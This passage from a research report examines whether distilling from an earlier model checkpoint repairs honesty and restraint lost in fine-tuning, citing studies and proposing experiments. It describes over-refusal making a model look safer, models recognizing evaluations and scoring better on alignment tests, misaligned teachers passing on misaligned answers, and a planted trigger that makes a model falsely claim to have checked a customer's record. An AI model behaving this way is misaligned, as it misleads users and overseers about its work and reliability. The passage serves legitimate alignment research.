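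That explanation is plausible when the new behavior amounts to ignoring an instruction, but it doesn't explain a specific preference for an animal. Tang and colleagues trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. These students lost a similar amount of general language ability but didn't acquire the preference.

Damage from training on stored text also doesn't explain why the teacher's identity matters so much. Askin and colleagues kept the stored text fixed and changed the teacher in off-policy runs. A teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced students that gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever of two models had written the text. With the same two sets of text, a teacher misaligned on sports summaries produced students that did so between 13% and 16% of the time. If the damage were the main cause, these rates should have depended more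 on the text.

General changes, such as becoming less willing to answer, can still make a repair look better than it is. A repaired assistant that answers less often has fewer chances to go wrong, so it can appear more honest and restrained. In a larger search on GLM-4-32B, Chen and colleagues measured ten safety problems at once. The highest-scoring model scored 48.0, against 21.6 for the best one they accepted, and was safer on nine of the ten problems, but they rejected it because it also refused more harmless requests.

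### What developers have disclosed

Large developers' use of distillation is better documented than its effect on dispositions. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* lists DeepSeek V4 and MiMo Flash v2 among the 2026 models trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The account of GLM-5's distillation stage gives no before-and-after scores. Nemotron 3 Ultra got better at declining questions it can't answer, but that improvement came from a specialist teacher, not an earlier checkpoint.

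Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows program, had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent design about 2,400 training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, the checkpoint scored 65% on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The checkpoint had not yet received most of its own alignment training, so this was new alignment training rather than restoring lost behavior. The study also did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is close to what an insurer would need to know before its next round of training.

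OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't prove a model is reliable across settings. In a separate post, OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment tests. A good alignment score after on-policy distillation could therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognize a test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* isolates the effect of a single training stage, a design that is also useful for studying a repair. It compares three models, one trained on documents about aligned behavior, one on documents about misaligned behavior and one on neither, all given the same fine-tuning. The developers first checked that the models had similar general ability, then tested their alignment with multiple-choice questions, chats and tasks that require actions. They left out safety training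 because it could strengthen or interfere with the effect they were measuring.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Researchers could test a repair the same way, by comparing one model at three points: as downloaded, after training on company documents, and after distillation from the downloaded model. They would first have to confirm that training on the documents had made the model less honest or less restrained. Honesty and restraint would each need several tests, including one withheld until the end. Researchers would also need to hold open-ended conversations with the model and check whether it refuses harmless requests.

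Researchers could test whether training on unrelated text restores honesty by comparing repairs that used only mathematics prompts, only general chat, and general chat with added questions where honesty is difficult. They could also give a copy of the teacher a harmless preference for owls and keep animals out of every prompt and rollout. If the student acquired the preference, that would show that the teacher can pass on traits that don't appear in the text. If it didn't, the case for restoring honesty through unrelated text, such as recipes and letters, would be much weaker.

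Rare failures require a different test, because waiting for them to appear would take too many prompts. The researchers could train a model to fail on a known trigger, such as falsely claiming to have checked a customer's record whenever a certain form number appears. They could then repair separate copies of the model, including the form number in 0, 1, 10 or 100 of the distillation prompts. If a repaired copy showed no failures in about 3,000 independent tests with the trigger, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1% on such prompts.

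Finally, the researchers would teach the student to use a payment tool that the teacher had never seen, and test whether the student declined unauthorized payments before and after the repair. They would compare repairs using the ordinary teacher with repairs using a teacher whose prompt included the tool's instructions and the company's payment rules. If the student declined more unauthorized payments only after repair with the second teacher, the company would have to supply rules for each new ability before using an old checkpoint to repair the model.
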